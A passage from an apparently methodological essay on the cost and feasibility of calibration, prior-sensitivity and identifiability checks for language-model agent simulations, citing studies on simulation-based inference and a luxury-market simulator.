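- *Prior sensitivity.* Repeating the study under other starting assumptions, such as different agent profiles, costs as much as the extra runs. Three alternatives with 35 three-day runs each would cost about $1,800 in CoordX World.
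- *Simulation-based calibration.* This tests whether the inference recovers known answers, and needs hundreds of simulations.
- *Identifiability.* The researcher checks whether different values of θ would produce distinguishable results, which again takes many simulations with known values.

*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) tests calibration by picking a true value at random, simulating data from it, drawing 1,000 samples from the inferred posterior and recording where the true value ranks among them. It repeats this 200 times. Every rank is equally likely if the inference is sound, but if the true value often ranks near the top or bottom, the method is overconfident. In the ICML paper's test, a statistic that should stay below 16.92 was between 5.2 and 9.9 with the correct temperature and above 1,500 with the wrong one.

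At $17 per run, 200 simulated data sets would cost $3,400, and the 1,000 that *OneFlowSBI* (2026) uses would cost $17,000. Such methods draw their posterior samples from a trained network, which takes little compute to query but needs its own simulations for training. If every posterior sample required a new run of the town, even 99 samples for each of 200 data sets would bring the total to 20,000 runs and $340,000.

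Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, made such checks practical by using a language model only once, to write the preferences of simulated buyers in a second-hand luxury market. Ordinary code did the rest, so they could run about 1,000 simulations for each of four market segments to test whether they could recover known values, and about 5,000 for each fit to real data. This approach would not work for a simulated town whose agents talk to each other, because it would remove the interaction the simulation is meant to study.

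There is also a more basic objection. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that repeated sampling from a model resembles Bayesian inference but isn't Bayesian inference, because good predictions don't imply a coherent set of probabilities behind them. In Emergence World, nobody has stated a prior or defined a true θ, so it is unclear what calibration would test. The first two parts of the standard are sensible for any study, but the other two make sense mainly for researchers who want to infer hidden properties of a population and have a simulator cheap enough to run thousands of times.

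Passing these checks would not make the simulation realistic, either. Shao and colleagues could recover their simulator's settings in all four segments of the luxury market, though with some overconfidence. Yet in each segment, the real network of buyers and brands lay outside the range the simulator could plausibly produce.
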